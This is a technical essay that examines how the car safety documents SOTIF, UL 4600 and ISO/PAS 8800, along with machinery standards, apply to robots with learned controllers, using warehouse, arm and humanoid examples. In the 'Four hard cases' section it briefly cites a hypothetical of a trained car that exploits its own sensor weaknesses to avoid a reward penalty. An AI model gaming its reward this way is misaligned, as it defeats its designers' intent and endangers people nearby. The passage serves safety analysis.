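# Applying the automotive standards SOTIF, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 to robots with learned controllers

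## Two traditions of safety engineering and the robots that fall between them

ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 are safety documents for automated vehicles, chiefly road vehicles. Their current editions date from 2022 to 2024, and much of their content concerns harm that a vehicle can do while all its parts work as designed. This is the subject of ISO 21448, whose title is "Safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). Like many automated cars, many robots in warehouses and factories now run on software that engineers train on data instead of writing line by line. But robots belong to an older and separate tradition, machinery safety, so how far the automotive concepts apply to these robots is an open question.

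Suppose an autonomous mobile robot (AMR), a wheeled robot that plans its own route, carries shelves through a warehouse. It slows down whenever its camera software recognises a person nearby. A worker crouches beside a pallet to pick up a dropped box. The software learned from pictures of people standing or walking, so it mistakes the crouching worker for a carton, and the robot drives on at full speed. A technician who examined the robot afterwards would find no fault in the camera, the computer or the brakes.

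This worker is invented, but safety engineers at robot firms plan for very similar cases. Negri (2026), in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots*, a talk from Amazon Robotics, analysed a mobile robot that shares its floor with staff around the clock. In one scenario, people wear yellow vests that the perception software was not trained to handle. The software reports a wrong classification with high confidence, and the motion controller issues no stop command although a person is within braking distance. Negri's entry for the cause includes the words "no component failure". In another scenario, the presence of 15 people and eight robots pushes the total delay to 116 milliseconds, although each component stays within its specification. Negri reports no accident behind either scenario.

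### How machinery safety works

Machinery safety begins with a risk assessment. Under ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine design, the designer sets the limits of the machine (its space, service life, intended uses and foreseeable misuse), lists the hazards, and estimates how severe and how likely the harm from each would be. The introduction to ISO's *Safety of machinery — Safety-related parts of control systems — Part 1* (2023) sets out a fixed order for reducing the risk. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by design, then adds safeguards, and relies on warnings and instructions last.

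The usual safeguard for a robot arm has been a fence with a door that stops the arm when somebody opens it. Where people and robots must share a space, designers limit the robot's speed and force instead. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats the robot standards ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 as fixed requirements that any new controller must meet. These standards cover force limits, speed monitoring and safety-rated stops. Negri's AMR is similarly limited to 1.0 metre per second within two metres of a person and 0.5 metres per second within one metre.

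Many of these safeguards depend on the control system. Engineers call each task it performs for them a safety function, meaning a function of the machine whose failure would immediately raise risk. DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e* (2017), a handbook from Germany's statutory accident insurers, gives examples such as a controlled stop, or a robot's evasive movement when a person enters its danger zone. A safety function runs from a sensor through some logic to an actuator, for instance from a light curtain through a safety controller to the switch that cuts power to a motor. The rest of the control system, which is usually far larger, handles ordinary operation, and engineers leave it out of the safety calculation.

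Functional safety is protection against hazards caused by hardware or software faults, such as a broken sensor or a coding error. For machines, ISO 13849-1 grades each safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e. The designer determines the required level from how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could still get out of the way. DGUV gives the example of a paper-cutting guillotine. The knife can sever a hand, the operator reaches under it all day, and nobody could pull back in time, so the light curtain and the other safety functions need PL e. If the operator had a realistic chance of escape, these functions would need PL d.

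Each level corresponds to a band of dangerous failures per hour:

- **PL b:** at least 3 × 10⁻⁶ and less than 10⁻⁵ per hour, or roughly one dangerous failure in 11 to 38 years of continuous running.
- **PL d:** at least 10⁻⁷ and less than 10⁻⁶ per hour, or roughly one in 114 to 1,140 years.

These figures come from the 2015 edition of the standard. The 2023 edition renamed the measure from a probability to an average frequency, but DGUV notes that this brought no technical change. To reach a given grade, the designer must not only achieve a low enough failure rate but also take measures against systematic failures, which are errors in specification, design or software present from the start.

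A performance level expresses how reliably a function works when triggered. The robot in the warehouse could have a PL d stop circuit and still hit the crouching worker, because the camera software never triggered a stop. Machinery engineers know that safeguards in the control system reduce risk only if the designer defined the safety function correctly at the outset, and according to DGUV, the 2023 edition places particular emphasis on this. The traditional solution is to use safeguards that don't depend on recognition, such as a laser scanner that stops the robot for any object inside a fixed zone. But the scanner also stops the robot for every stray carton, which reduces throughput, so manufacturers have a reason to let a trained classifier decide when the robot may keep moving.

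### What a learned controller is

A learned controller, or learned policy, is control software whose behaviour comes from training on data or from trial and error. The classifier in the warehouse handles only perception, but in a growing number of robots the trained network also determines the movements.

Many walking robots, and some robots that navigate, use a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is a neural network that takes in sensor readings (joint angles, body tilt, sometimes camera images) and outputs motor commands many times a second. Engineers train it mostly in simulation, scoring each time step with a reward that adds points for forward speed and deducts them for falls and wasted energy. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected total reward. The engineers choose the reward and the simulated terrain, but they don't write rules for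 specific situations, such as where a foot should land on a wet ramp.

For manipulation, the newer kind of controller is the vision-language-action (VLA) model. It receives camera images, an instruction in ordinary language and the state of the robot, and it generates movements in real time, often in a single network from end to end, as *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026) describes. Training usually works by imitation. People record demonstrations, each of them a sequence of states *s(t)* and actions *a(t)*. A state holds the instruction, the images and the joint angles; an action might be a small displacement of the gripper. In the notation of *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), the policy π, with adjustable weights θ, learns to match ρ, the distribution of actions that the demonstrations contain for each state:

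*a(t) ~ π^θ(· | s(t)) ≈ ρ(· | s(t))*

This formula has no term for harm. A policy that fits the demonstrations perfectly reproduces what the demonstrators did in the situations they happened to encounter, so even a well-trained policy cannot guarantee safe execution. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) identifies two further gaps. The policy does not represent what its action will lead to, and it cannot abstain, so it produces a movement in an unfamiliar scene just as it does in a familiar one.

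A safety engineer normally compares behaviour with a specification. For a conventional arm, the program fixes the path, and a reviewer can check it against the layout of the cell. For a VLA model, the nearest equivalent is a set of demonstrations and a very large set of weights, and neither lets a reviewer work out what the arm will do when a sleeve hangs over the tray. Negri argues that the classical machine standards rest on three assumptions that fail for fleets of learning-based robots: designers specify behaviour fully in advance, they can enumerate the faults, and they validate once. The first criticism is hard to dispute, but the second is a little unfair to ISO 13849-1, which also includes measures against systematic failures, and nobody can list those as they would the failures of a relay. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a report on a panel of automotive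 and robotics engineers, reaches the same conclusion by considering the data: a robot that functions normally but misses an infrequent pattern of human behaviour may still pose an unacceptable risk.

Better tests of the policy only partly help to show that a robot meets a standard. *Physical AI* (2026), another survey, observes that learned policies and the filters around them provide evidence about components, whereas conformity with a standard has to be shown for the integrated system under its operating conditions. The same policy therefore needs a separate assessment when it runs on a heavier arm or beside a busier aisle.

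### Why carmakers needed more than ISO 26262

Carmakers ran into this difficulty when they began to sell vehicles that interpret the road for themselves. They already had a functional safety standard, the ISO 26262 series, for hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. Engineers who apply it assume that the intended function is safe and guard against departures from it. But an automatic emergency brake may overlook a pedestrian in heavy rain even when nothing in it has malfunctioned.

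The introduction to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) describes how a system free of the faults ISO 26262 covers can still behave dangerously. It may fail to perceive its surroundings correctly, cope badly with variations in sensor input or weather, or make decisions that surprise the people around it. ISO adds that these causes matter particularly where machine learning is used, and it treats safety of the intended functionality as a complement to ISO 26262, which still applies to faults.

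### The three automotive documents

**ISO 21448** was published as a full International Standard in June 2022, replacing a provisional specification from 2019. It offers an argument framework, with guidance on design, testing and operation, for keeping the risk from functional insufficiencies (shortfalls in a fault-free system) and foreseeable misuse at a reasonable level. It applies where safety depends on proper situational awareness derived from complex sensors and algorithms. That description would fit an AMR quite well, but the standard covers only series-production road vehicles, excluding mopeds. It also excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, cybersecurity, and functions with well-established test methods, such as airbags. ISO has listed the standard as due for revision since 14 October 2025. ISO's page for the second edition, *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*,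 repeats the 2022 scope, including the restriction to road vehicles.

**UL 4600** comes from UL, an American safety-standards organisation. It mainly requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), offered a general framework with light road vehicles as its worked example. UL expected many of its prompts to suit other autonomous systems but did not specifically try to write extensive prompts for them. The third and current edition appeared in March 2023 and added autonomous lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Of the three documents, UL 4600 comes closest to covering robots. UL names mining, agriculture, maintenance and light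 drones as possible applications, and it expects later product standards to tailor the text to special uses. However, the formal scope in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) refers to vehicles that operate without human supervision. An AMR can plausibly count as such a vehicle, but an arm bolted to a bench cannot.

**ISO/PAS 8800**, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can publish before it has the agreement required for a full International Standard. It was published in December 2024 by the same subcommittee as ISO 21448 and covers safety-related vehicle systems that use AI, mainly machine learning. It too applies only to series-production road vehicles. Its scope also lets developers of AI elements outside the vehicle that can affect its safety, such as object detection by roadside equipment, use the document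 as a reference where their own field has no guidance, but this does not extend to warehouse robots.

This specification is also the least settled of the three. ISO has listed it as due for revision since 10 February 2026 and shows two earlier follow-up projects as abandoned. On 7 October 2026, ISO registered two parts of a planned International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will define the vocabulary and concepts for the series, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements that do not depend on the application. Both parts are still restricted to road vehicles. Work on a companion report about automotive use cases began in June, according to DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026). Robot makers who adopt terms from the 2024 specification should therefore expect some of them to change, and there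 is no sign so far that ISO plans to extend the scope to robots.

Neither ISO nor UL wrote any of these documents for robot arms. An arm manufacturer can borrow their concepts, but their scopes give it no basis for claiming conformity.

### The operational design domain

One automotive concept already applied to robots is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system's designers mean it to work. For an automated car, these might be motorways, daylight and dry roads. Negri's ODD for the AMR specifies a structured indoor warehouse, speeds up to 2.0 metres per second, lighting between 1,000 and 10,000 lux, people present at all times, and no more than 40 robots in a zone. An ODD is similar to what machine designers call the "limits of the machine", but includes more detail about the surroundings that the sensors must interpret.

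The concept carries over to AMRs almost unchanged, but arms and legged robots need entries that a road vehicle does not. An arm under a VLA model needs a list of the objects it may handle and limits on the instructions it may receive, because their wording now affects how it moves. A walking robot needs limits on slope, grip and load. All of these robots must also be able to detect when they have left the domain, and Negri's baseline robot could not detect unusual lighting. The proposed remedy, still under development in March 2026, is a separate supervisor that detects unfamiliar inputs and slows the robot to 0.5 metres per second within two seconds.

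Deciding how finely to specify the conditions is harder. Negri's entry for people reads "pickers, maintenance, supervisors" and mentions neither clothing nor posture, so a picker who wears a yellow vest or crouches is still inside the domain.

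## Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 21448 has a name for a domain entry that lists pickers but leaves out how they dress or stand: an insufficiency of specification. This is one of two kinds of functional insufficiency, the central concept of the standard. ISO (2022) defines them as follows:

- **Insufficiency of specification:** a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behaviour" or an inability to deal with certain foreseeable misuse, when a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, the specified following distance for adaptive cruise control is incomplete, so the car drives too close to the one ahead.
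- **Performance insufficiency:** a "limitation of the technical capability" that contributes to the same results in the same way. ISO mentions limited computing performance, sensor range and actuation.

A shortfall that endangers nobody meets neither definition. An AMR that takes needlessly long routes is inefficient, but it has no functional insufficiency. ISO calls a shortfall a "potential" insufficiency while engineers are still finding out whether it can be dangerous.

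A triggering condition is the specific condition in a scenario that sets off the system's reaction, such as the worker's crouch. ISO distinguishes the resulting output of a single element from the behaviour of the whole vehicle. In the warehouse, the camera software's wrong label, "carton", is an "output insufficiency", and the robot's failure to slow down is the hazardous behaviour. If a laser scanner would have stopped the robot anyway, the weak classifier is dangerous only in combination with a weakness in the scanner, which ISO calls a multiple-point insufficiency.

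A fault makes a system depart from its intended function. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) starts from the usual chain in safety engineering, in which a fault produces an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) instead uses software terminology, in which the error comes first, sometimes as a human mistake, and appears in the software as a fault. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats the two separately because they need different countermeasures.

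The following table sorts some invented mishaps of the warehouse robot by these definitions.

| What happened | Class | Treatment in ISO 21448 |
|---|---|---|
| A loose cable blanks the camera | Fault | Excluded; ISO 26262 covers it in cars |
| The requirements mention only people who stand or walk | Insufficiency of specification | Included |
| The requirements mention crouching people, but the classifier often misses them | Performance insufficiency | Included |
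| A supervisor sends the robot into a dark yard that the manual rules out | Direct misuse | Included, as a potential triggering condition |
| A worker assigned to watch the robot looks at a phone instead | Indirect misuse | Included, because it makes harm harder to avert |
| A technician tapes over the scanner | Deliberate alteration | Excluded |
| A worker rides on the robot for fun | Deliberate abuse | Excluded |

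Robot makers shouldn't copy the last two exclusions without thought. If a scanner halts the robot for every stray carton, staff have an everyday reason to disable the scanner, so this kind of tampering is easy to foresee.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, number the four areas:

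| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

For the warehouse robot, a person standing upright in good light is in Area 1. Crouching workers are in Area 2 once a test reveals the problem. Yellow vests were in Area 3 until somebody thought of them. Area 4 might include a worker carrying a ladder, whom the robot happens to avoid although nobody considered the case.

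The aim of SOTIF is to reduce the risk in Areas 2 and 3. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) regards the explicit treatment of unknown, unsafe scenarios (Area 3) as SOTIF's original contribution. But nobody can count these scenarios, so developers can only estimate the risk remaining in Area 3 from what they find by searching.

### From specification to field monitoring

The standard turns this aim into a cycle. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, describe it clause by clause for cars. Applied to the AMR, it would run as follows:

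1. **Specification and design (Clause 5).** The team writes down the robot's tasks, its ODD, the rules for its behaviour and the system design.
2. **Hazard evaluation (Clause 6).** The team lists hazardous behaviours, such as driving on towards a person, without yet asking what might cause them. It rates severity, exposure and controllability (whether the people involved could still avert the harm), and sets acceptance criteria. If a hazard falls in the lowest class for severity or controllability, the team may accept the risk at this point.
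3. **Search for causes (Clause 7).** The team looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, with methods that differ between arms, AMRs and walking robots. It then estimates how likely the hazardous behaviour is and compares the risk with the acceptance criteria.
4. **Modification (Clause 8).** If the risk is too high here or at any later step, the team changes the system. ISO's headings for this clause include system modification, functional restrictions and handing over authority. The team might retrain the classifier, lower the speed limit in picking aisles, or let the robot call an operator.
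5. **Testing (Clauses 9 to 11).** The team plans its tests, checks the known hazardous scenarios, and then explores in search of unknown ones.
6. **Release (Clause 12).** The team evaluates the residual risk and recommends for or against release.
7. **Operation (Clause 13).** The operator and the manufacturer watch for new problems in the field and feed them back into the earlier steps.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a pedestrian emergency brake, includes a simplified diagram of the process. In the diagram, if the risk is still too high after an evaluation, the process returns to modification and then to the requirements.

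None of these steps depends on a road, and an AMR developer could follow them in the same order. However, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises ISO 21448 for assuming that developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment, even though the standard expects them to identify scenarios by iteration. This assumption is even weaker for a robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model. Customers can give such an arm a new task by typing a sentence, so developers may have to return to the first step long after release. The maker must either limit the permitted instructions or treat new kinds of task as modifications.

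Field monitoring therefore becomes more important. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem et al., 2025) argues that developers of automated vehicles cannot foresee every situation, and that a good safety culture means being able to ground the fleet in severe cases until they have fixed the problem. A robot maker would likewise need to be able to take its customers' robots out of service.

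### Four hard cases

Suppose a robot arm in a canteen lifts a wet glass, which slips and shatters beside a worker's hand. If a worn sensor overstated the grip force, the arm has a fault. If every part works but the fingers can't hold wet glass, the arm has a performance insufficiency, since ISO's examples include limited actuation. ISO's definition also covers relevant elements that are not electronic, so it includes the rubber pads on the fingers. If nobody considered wet glasses when writing the requirements, there is an insufficiency of specification.

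With a learned controller, the last two diagnoses are hard to tell apart. The demonstrations may have contained only dry glasses. UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence Are Addressed* (2025), a consultancy's account of ISO/PAS 8800, discusses a similar gap, an animal missing from a car's training data, and classes it as a specification insufficiency. But an engineer could also say that the requirement covered all glasses and the policy lacked the skill to meet it. Either way, the remedy is to record demonstrations with wet glasses or exclude wet glasses from the ODD.

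A policy can also perform the wrong task well. For example, an arm asked for a spoon might smoothly and accurately hand over the knife next to it, blade first. Measures of motion quality would not detect the error. If the model misinterpreted the instruction, the error is a performance insufficiency.

The classification is harder when engineers rewarded the wrong thing. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, imagine a car that loses reward for driving too close to others and learns to exploit weaknesses in its sensors so that it no longer detects the distance. They attribute this behaviour to a fault in the reward function and conclude that ISO 26262 already covers it. Under the later ISO 21448, a badly chosen reward looks more like an insufficiency of specification. That label is more useful because a reviewer who checked the software against the reward as written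 would find no discrepancy. Applying either label requires a statement of the right behaviour, and robots have no traffic code to provide one.

In the third case, a person interrupts a light curtain, the safety controller cuts the power, and a two-legged robot in mid-stride topples onto the person. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, call this problem the "fail-passive gap". Under machinery standards, a machine without power counts as safe, but a walking robot has to actively keep its balance. The team connected a humanoid to a certified chain of light curtain, emergency stop, safety controller and wireless link. They could quantify the reliability of this external chain with established methods, but the robot's own reaction to the stop command remained uncertifiable.

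The stop command arrived and the robot obeyed it, so no component failed here. The designers specified "unpowered" as the safe state, which is an insufficiency of specification at the level of the whole robot, triggered by a stop command in mid-stride. The concept fits, although ISO 21448 is meant for functions whose safety depends on awareness of the surroundings, and this robot did not misperceive anything. The obvious remedy is a controlled stop in which the robot keeps its balance, but if a learned policy does the balancing, its insufficiencies become part of the safety function. *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026) describes verifying and certifying the safety of such policies as an open problem.

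In the last case, an update to an arm's policy makes it sort parcels faster, but the arm no longer pauses when a hand enters the tray. Salay and colleagues explain that training usually searches for a local optimum and may produce a different result even from the same data, so engineers cannot easily reuse parts of an earlier safety assessment. If the requirements mention the pause, the new version violates them, and a test should catch this before release. But the old version may have paused only because its demonstrators were cautious. Then no document mentions the pause, no test checks for it, and its loss reveals an insufficiency of specification that the old version's pause had masked by chance.

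The four areas need an amendment for such cases. The team has classified "hand in tray" as Area 1, but with the new version the scenario is hazardous without anyone knowing, so it belongs in Area 3. Knowledge about scenarios therefore applies to only one version of a policy, and the team has to establish it again after retraining. The contents list of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a subclause on retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, so ISO evidently expects something similar for cars.

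### Can a learned policy have a fault?

So far, the classification has relied on being able to tell a fault from an insufficiency. A sceptic can argue that learned controllers make this impossible:

1. A fault shows itself as a deviation from specified behaviour.
2. A learned controller has no complete specification.
3. Where there is no specification, no behaviour can deviate from it.
4. So a learned controller cannot have a fault, and the line between fault and insufficiency vanishes.

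The first premise follows ISO's usage fairly closely, since ISO defines the intended functionality, from which a fault departs, as the "specified functionality".

The second premise is also well supported. Salay and colleagues note that ISO 26262 assumes fully specified components, whereas a training set is necessarily incomplete. They add that some functions may be "inherently unspecifiable", because no list of rules captures exactly what counts as a pedestrian. Burton likewise considers it infeasible to specify correct outputs completely for all but the most trivial applications. ISO/PAS 8800 even includes this gap in its definition of an AI model. As Nolte and colleagues quote the definition, such a model draws inferences "without being completely defined by human knowledge".

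The argument goes wrong between the second and third premises. A controller without a *complete* specification may still have a partial one. Burton proposes to specify constraints in place of correct outputs. Whenever an input *i* satisfies the assumptions *A*, the output of the system *M* must satisfy the guarantees *G*:

*for all i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))*

For the parcel arm, *i* would consist of the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles, and *A* would require the scene to lie within the ODD. *G* might require the gripper to stay below a certain speed while a hand is in the tray. A fast movement towards the hand then deviates from the specification, even though nobody specified a single correct movement. Engineers can't prove such a condition for every input, so they estimate how often it holds and compare that estimate with a numerical target.

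An error does not always presuppose a specification. Czarnecki and Kuwajima quote the definition in ISO 26262, under which an error is a departure from the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". A classifier that labels a worker as a carton is wrong because a worker was there, whatever the requirements say. The definition helps much less with action than with perception. Czarnecki and Kuwajima point out that planning has no ground truth, and that one can only judge the quality of a plan or its distance from a desired policy. The objection that a network without a specification cannot be in error is therefore stronger for a network that outputs movements than for one that outputs labels.

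Another reply treats the training data as an approximate specification. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) accepts that learned models lack a design specification, but says that carefully designed training data indirectly forms a large part of one. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) argues that training data can't replace a specification, because a specification is valuable for covering a potentially infinite set of cases, while a training set covers only the cases it contains.

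In practice, training data tend to make a weak specification. In the interviews for *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), four practitioners reported a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, and the study describes the selection as discovery by experiment. Robot demonstrations can also include unsafe behaviour. If a demonstrator always reached past a colleague's face, a policy that does the same conforms to its data. It works better to check the data against a separate specification. If a team requires a certain share of the data to show wet glasses or crouching people, an auditor can identify a missing category or a wrong label as a defect.

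The scope of ISO/PAS 8800 includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives missed objects, "ghost" objects and wrongly predicted trajectories as examples of output insufficiencies. Engineers can therefore record an output as insufficient without first deciding which document it contradicted. Malfunctions of the AI system are covered by an adapted ISO 26262, and its functional insufficiencies by an extended ISO 21448. The scope of the planned successor, ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, refers to "AI errors" instead.

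The category of output insufficiency works best for robots whose controllers consist of separate parts. A classifier's wrong label is an output insufficiency, and the collision course that may follow is a hazardous behaviour. An end-to-end policy outputs the movement itself, so the two are nearly the same. How long an insufficiency lasts also matters. Czarnecki and Kuwajima observe that a single missed detection is usually harmless because the car can brake harder afterwards, while a persistent miss leads to a collision. Likewise, a policy that issues commands many times a second needs limits on runs of bad commands more than on single ones.

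A learned controller can have many ordinary faults. Burton separates insufficiencies in the trained model from faults in the hardware or software that executes it, and leaves the latter to existing functional safety standards. Salay and colleagues likewise treat random changes to a neuron's connections during operation as a conventional software fault. Such faults can be judged against a complete specification because, once training ends, the stored weights and the inference code fix the intended computation exactly, even if nobody can explain it. A robot that loads the wrong weights, or reads millimetres as centimetres, deviates from that computation.

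The objection would also imply that hand-written planners cannot have faults, a conclusion nobody draws. Nolte and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the open world and only part of it to machine learning. A hand-written planner in a busy warehouse also meets situations that its requirements do not cover.

Engineers can still distinguish faults from insufficiencies in robots if they classify failures by cause. A failure is a fault if the robot did not execute the trained policy correctly, and an insufficiency if it did but the policy was not good enough. The distinction between specification and performance insufficiencies is much less firm. It remains useful as a prompt during analysis, but a team that can't agree on the label for the wet glass can leave the matter open with little harm.

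### What the label changes

Classification determines which components receive a safety analysis at all. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analysed a hands-off driving feature that switches on by mistake outside its ODD. In their functional safety analysis, they assigned the event no integrity level, on the grounds that the driver remains responsible. In their SOTIF analysis of the same event, they found possible severe injuries and limited controllability, which calls for an assessment of the residual risk. The paper comes from the chipmaker Qualcomm and presents a worked example without accident data, but the reasoning applies directly to robots. The classifier in the warehouse is not part of any safety function, so a machinery engineer may leave it out of the calculation, but an analysis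 of functional insufficiencies has to include it.

Faults and insufficiencies also need different remedies. A second identical computer helps against random hardware faults, but if a policy mistakes a crouching worker for a carton, a second copy of it will make the same mistake. Salay and colleagues therefore recommend redundant recognisers with different models and different training sets. A technician can replace a broken cable in the one robot it affects, whereas an insufficiency is present in every robot that runs the same policy. The response to an insufficiency therefore has to cover the whole fleet, such as a lower speed limit until a new version of the policy is ready.

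It can be difficult to tell a fault from an insufficiency after an incident. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that the opacity of modern policies makes it extremely hard to understand why one failed. But an investigator can identify many execution faults without understanding the policy, by replaying the recorded inputs through the approved version on a reference computer. If the commands differ from those in the robot's log by more than rounding, something went wrong in the execution. If they match, the likely cause is the policy or the sensors that supplied the inputs, and checking the sensors can show which. This only works if the robot stores its raw inputs, its software version and any random numbers the policy used, so the designers have to build in this logging before the first incident.

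## What machinery standards say about performance limits

The distinction between faults and insufficiencies comes from car engineering, and no machinery standard has "intended functionality" in its title. *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*, an undated article from the automation trade association A3 by Schmitt, Nava and Beam of the consultancy Reynolds & Moore, says that carmakers have formalised the analysis of performance limits, while industrial sectors are still adapting their standards and leave more to interpretation. Most of the machinery documents support this claim. Machinery engineers have still dealt with fault-free systems that perform badly, and the sensor standards contained performance requirements long before ISO 21448 existed.

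### Hazards of machines that work

ISO 12100 has always required designers to identify hazards whether or not a fault causes them. The knife of a paper-cutting guillotine, for example, is dangerous even when every part works. An AMR that keeps driving towards a crouching worker presents an ordinary impact hazard, so a risk assessment that omits it is incomplete.

ISO 12100 gives much less help with finding out when the hazard will occur. It has no equivalent of the search for triggering conditions in ISO 21448, or of that standard's exploratory tests for unknown scenarios, so a designer can write down "collision with a person" without considering whether a yellow vest could trigger one. This hardly matters for a guillotine, because the knife makes the same stroke every time. But a learned policy behaves differently from scene to scene, and most of the work is finding the scenes in which it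 behaves badly.

The committee responsible for machinery safety took up machine learning in ISO/TR 22100-5, a six-page technical report on how to apply the ISO 12100 risk assessment to it. In the introduction, ISO (2021) remarks that machine learning "has not been a subject of machinery safety until now". One example of a harmless application is a packaging robot that works out how to load items of random sizes onto a pallet without exceeding a set size or weight. (A pallet can also topple, so the example is harmless only if those limits guarantee a stable stack.)

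The report's two scope exclusions remove many of the difficult cases. It does not apply to learning applications "designed to act beyond specified limits" with unpredictable effects, and it does not address AI in safety systems, such as safety-related sensors. The warehouse robot's classifier therefore falls outside the report if the robot's makers rely on it to protect people. Otherwise, the report applies as long as the robot acts within specified limits. Engineers can specify limits for speed and floor area fairly easily, but it is much harder to specify them for an arm that a customer has told to tidy the kitchen.

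### Reliable stops and limited forces

IEC 62061 serves the same purpose as ISO 13849-1 but grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), which runs from 1 to 3 for machinery. Like a performance level, a SIL does not measure how well a function works in an unusual scene. An assessor can object to a wrong specification under the measures against systematic failures, but a policy that only steers the robot is not part of any safety function, so neither standard covers it.

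ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, also limits what a robot may do to a person on contact. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions. The newer edition has more detailed functional safety requirements, aligned with the current versions of ISO 13849-1 and IEC 62061. It incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification that limits force, pressure and speed for robots that work beside people.

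A force limit applies whatever caused the contact. If a policy misjudges the position of a worker's hand, the arm may push no harder than if a sensor had failed. ISO 10218 therefore restricts a fault-free robot that performs badly, but only by limiting how severe a contact may be. It leaves other limits, such as how often the policy may bump into people or pick up the wrong object, to the risk assessment for each installation.

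### What protective sensors must detect

The closest counterpart to SOTIF is in the IEC 61496 series, which covers protective sensors such as light curtains and laser scanners. The manufacturer must state the smallest object that the device detects and demonstrate this with standardised test pieces. For laser scanners, these include very dark pieces that reflect little light. A scanner that cannot detect black trousers would fail this test even if it had no fault. ISO 21448 would call this weakness a performance insufficiency.

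Such a test is possible because the scanner only has to detect any object of a certain size in its field, without recognising whether it is a person. A scanner that passes may still be unsuitable for a particular robot. If it is mounted near the floor, it monitors a flat plane at about shin height, so it can miss a head or an arm that leans into the robot's path from above.

IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, extends this approach to sensors and combinations of sensors that have no adequate product standard. The developer has to establish what the sensor can detect and how conditions such as dust or sunlight affect detection. A maker who wants to use the warehouse robot's camera to protect people could start with this specification. But it covers only sensors, so it doesn't address failures such as an arm gripping a wet glass badly after detecting it correctly.

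### AI inside and outside the safety function

ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (January 2024), is the most detailed published document on AI in functional safety. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. Its preview text limits all three uses to protective devices. The report offers no method for using AI in the other two steps of risk reduction, inherently safe design and user information. For performance limits, a note refers readers to ISO 21448, whose scope covers only road vehicles.

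The report also contains an example of a scheme that sorts AI by its influence on safety:

- **Usage level A:** AI runs inside a safety-related system, either where it can make automated decisions (A1) or where it can't, as in some diagnostics (A2).
- **Usage level B:** engineers use AI only while developing such a system.
- **Usage level C:** AI is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly.
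- **Usage level D:** AI is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because of sufficient segregation and control of its behaviour.

A camera classifier that triggers the robot's protective stop would be at level A1. A learned policy that only steers the robot would be at C or D, depending on how well the designers have isolated the safety function from it.

ISO and IEC are developing a follow-up, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series. According to BSI, the British standards body, the series was originally proposed because general functional safety standards do not comprehensively address AI in safety-critical systems. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* states that Part 1 will contain requirements for use together with existing functional safety standards. Part 2 will give guidance and Part 3 examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes a joint working group of AI and functional safety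 experts.

The series was still a draft in August 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* had closed on 11 April, and MassRobotics' *Understanding ISO/IEC TS 22440* advertised a two-day course that used the latest draft. The planned scope keeps the same focus on safety functions. The series will treat a policy that performs badly outside those functions mainly as something from which a conventional safety function has to protect people.

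The EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes a similar distinction. It requires an independent body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. This requirement does not cover a learned policy that performs no safety function. *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing policies for industrial robots and autonomous vehicles are insufficient for AI that acts in the physical world, and recommends mandatory testing and certification.

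### The case for a protective layer

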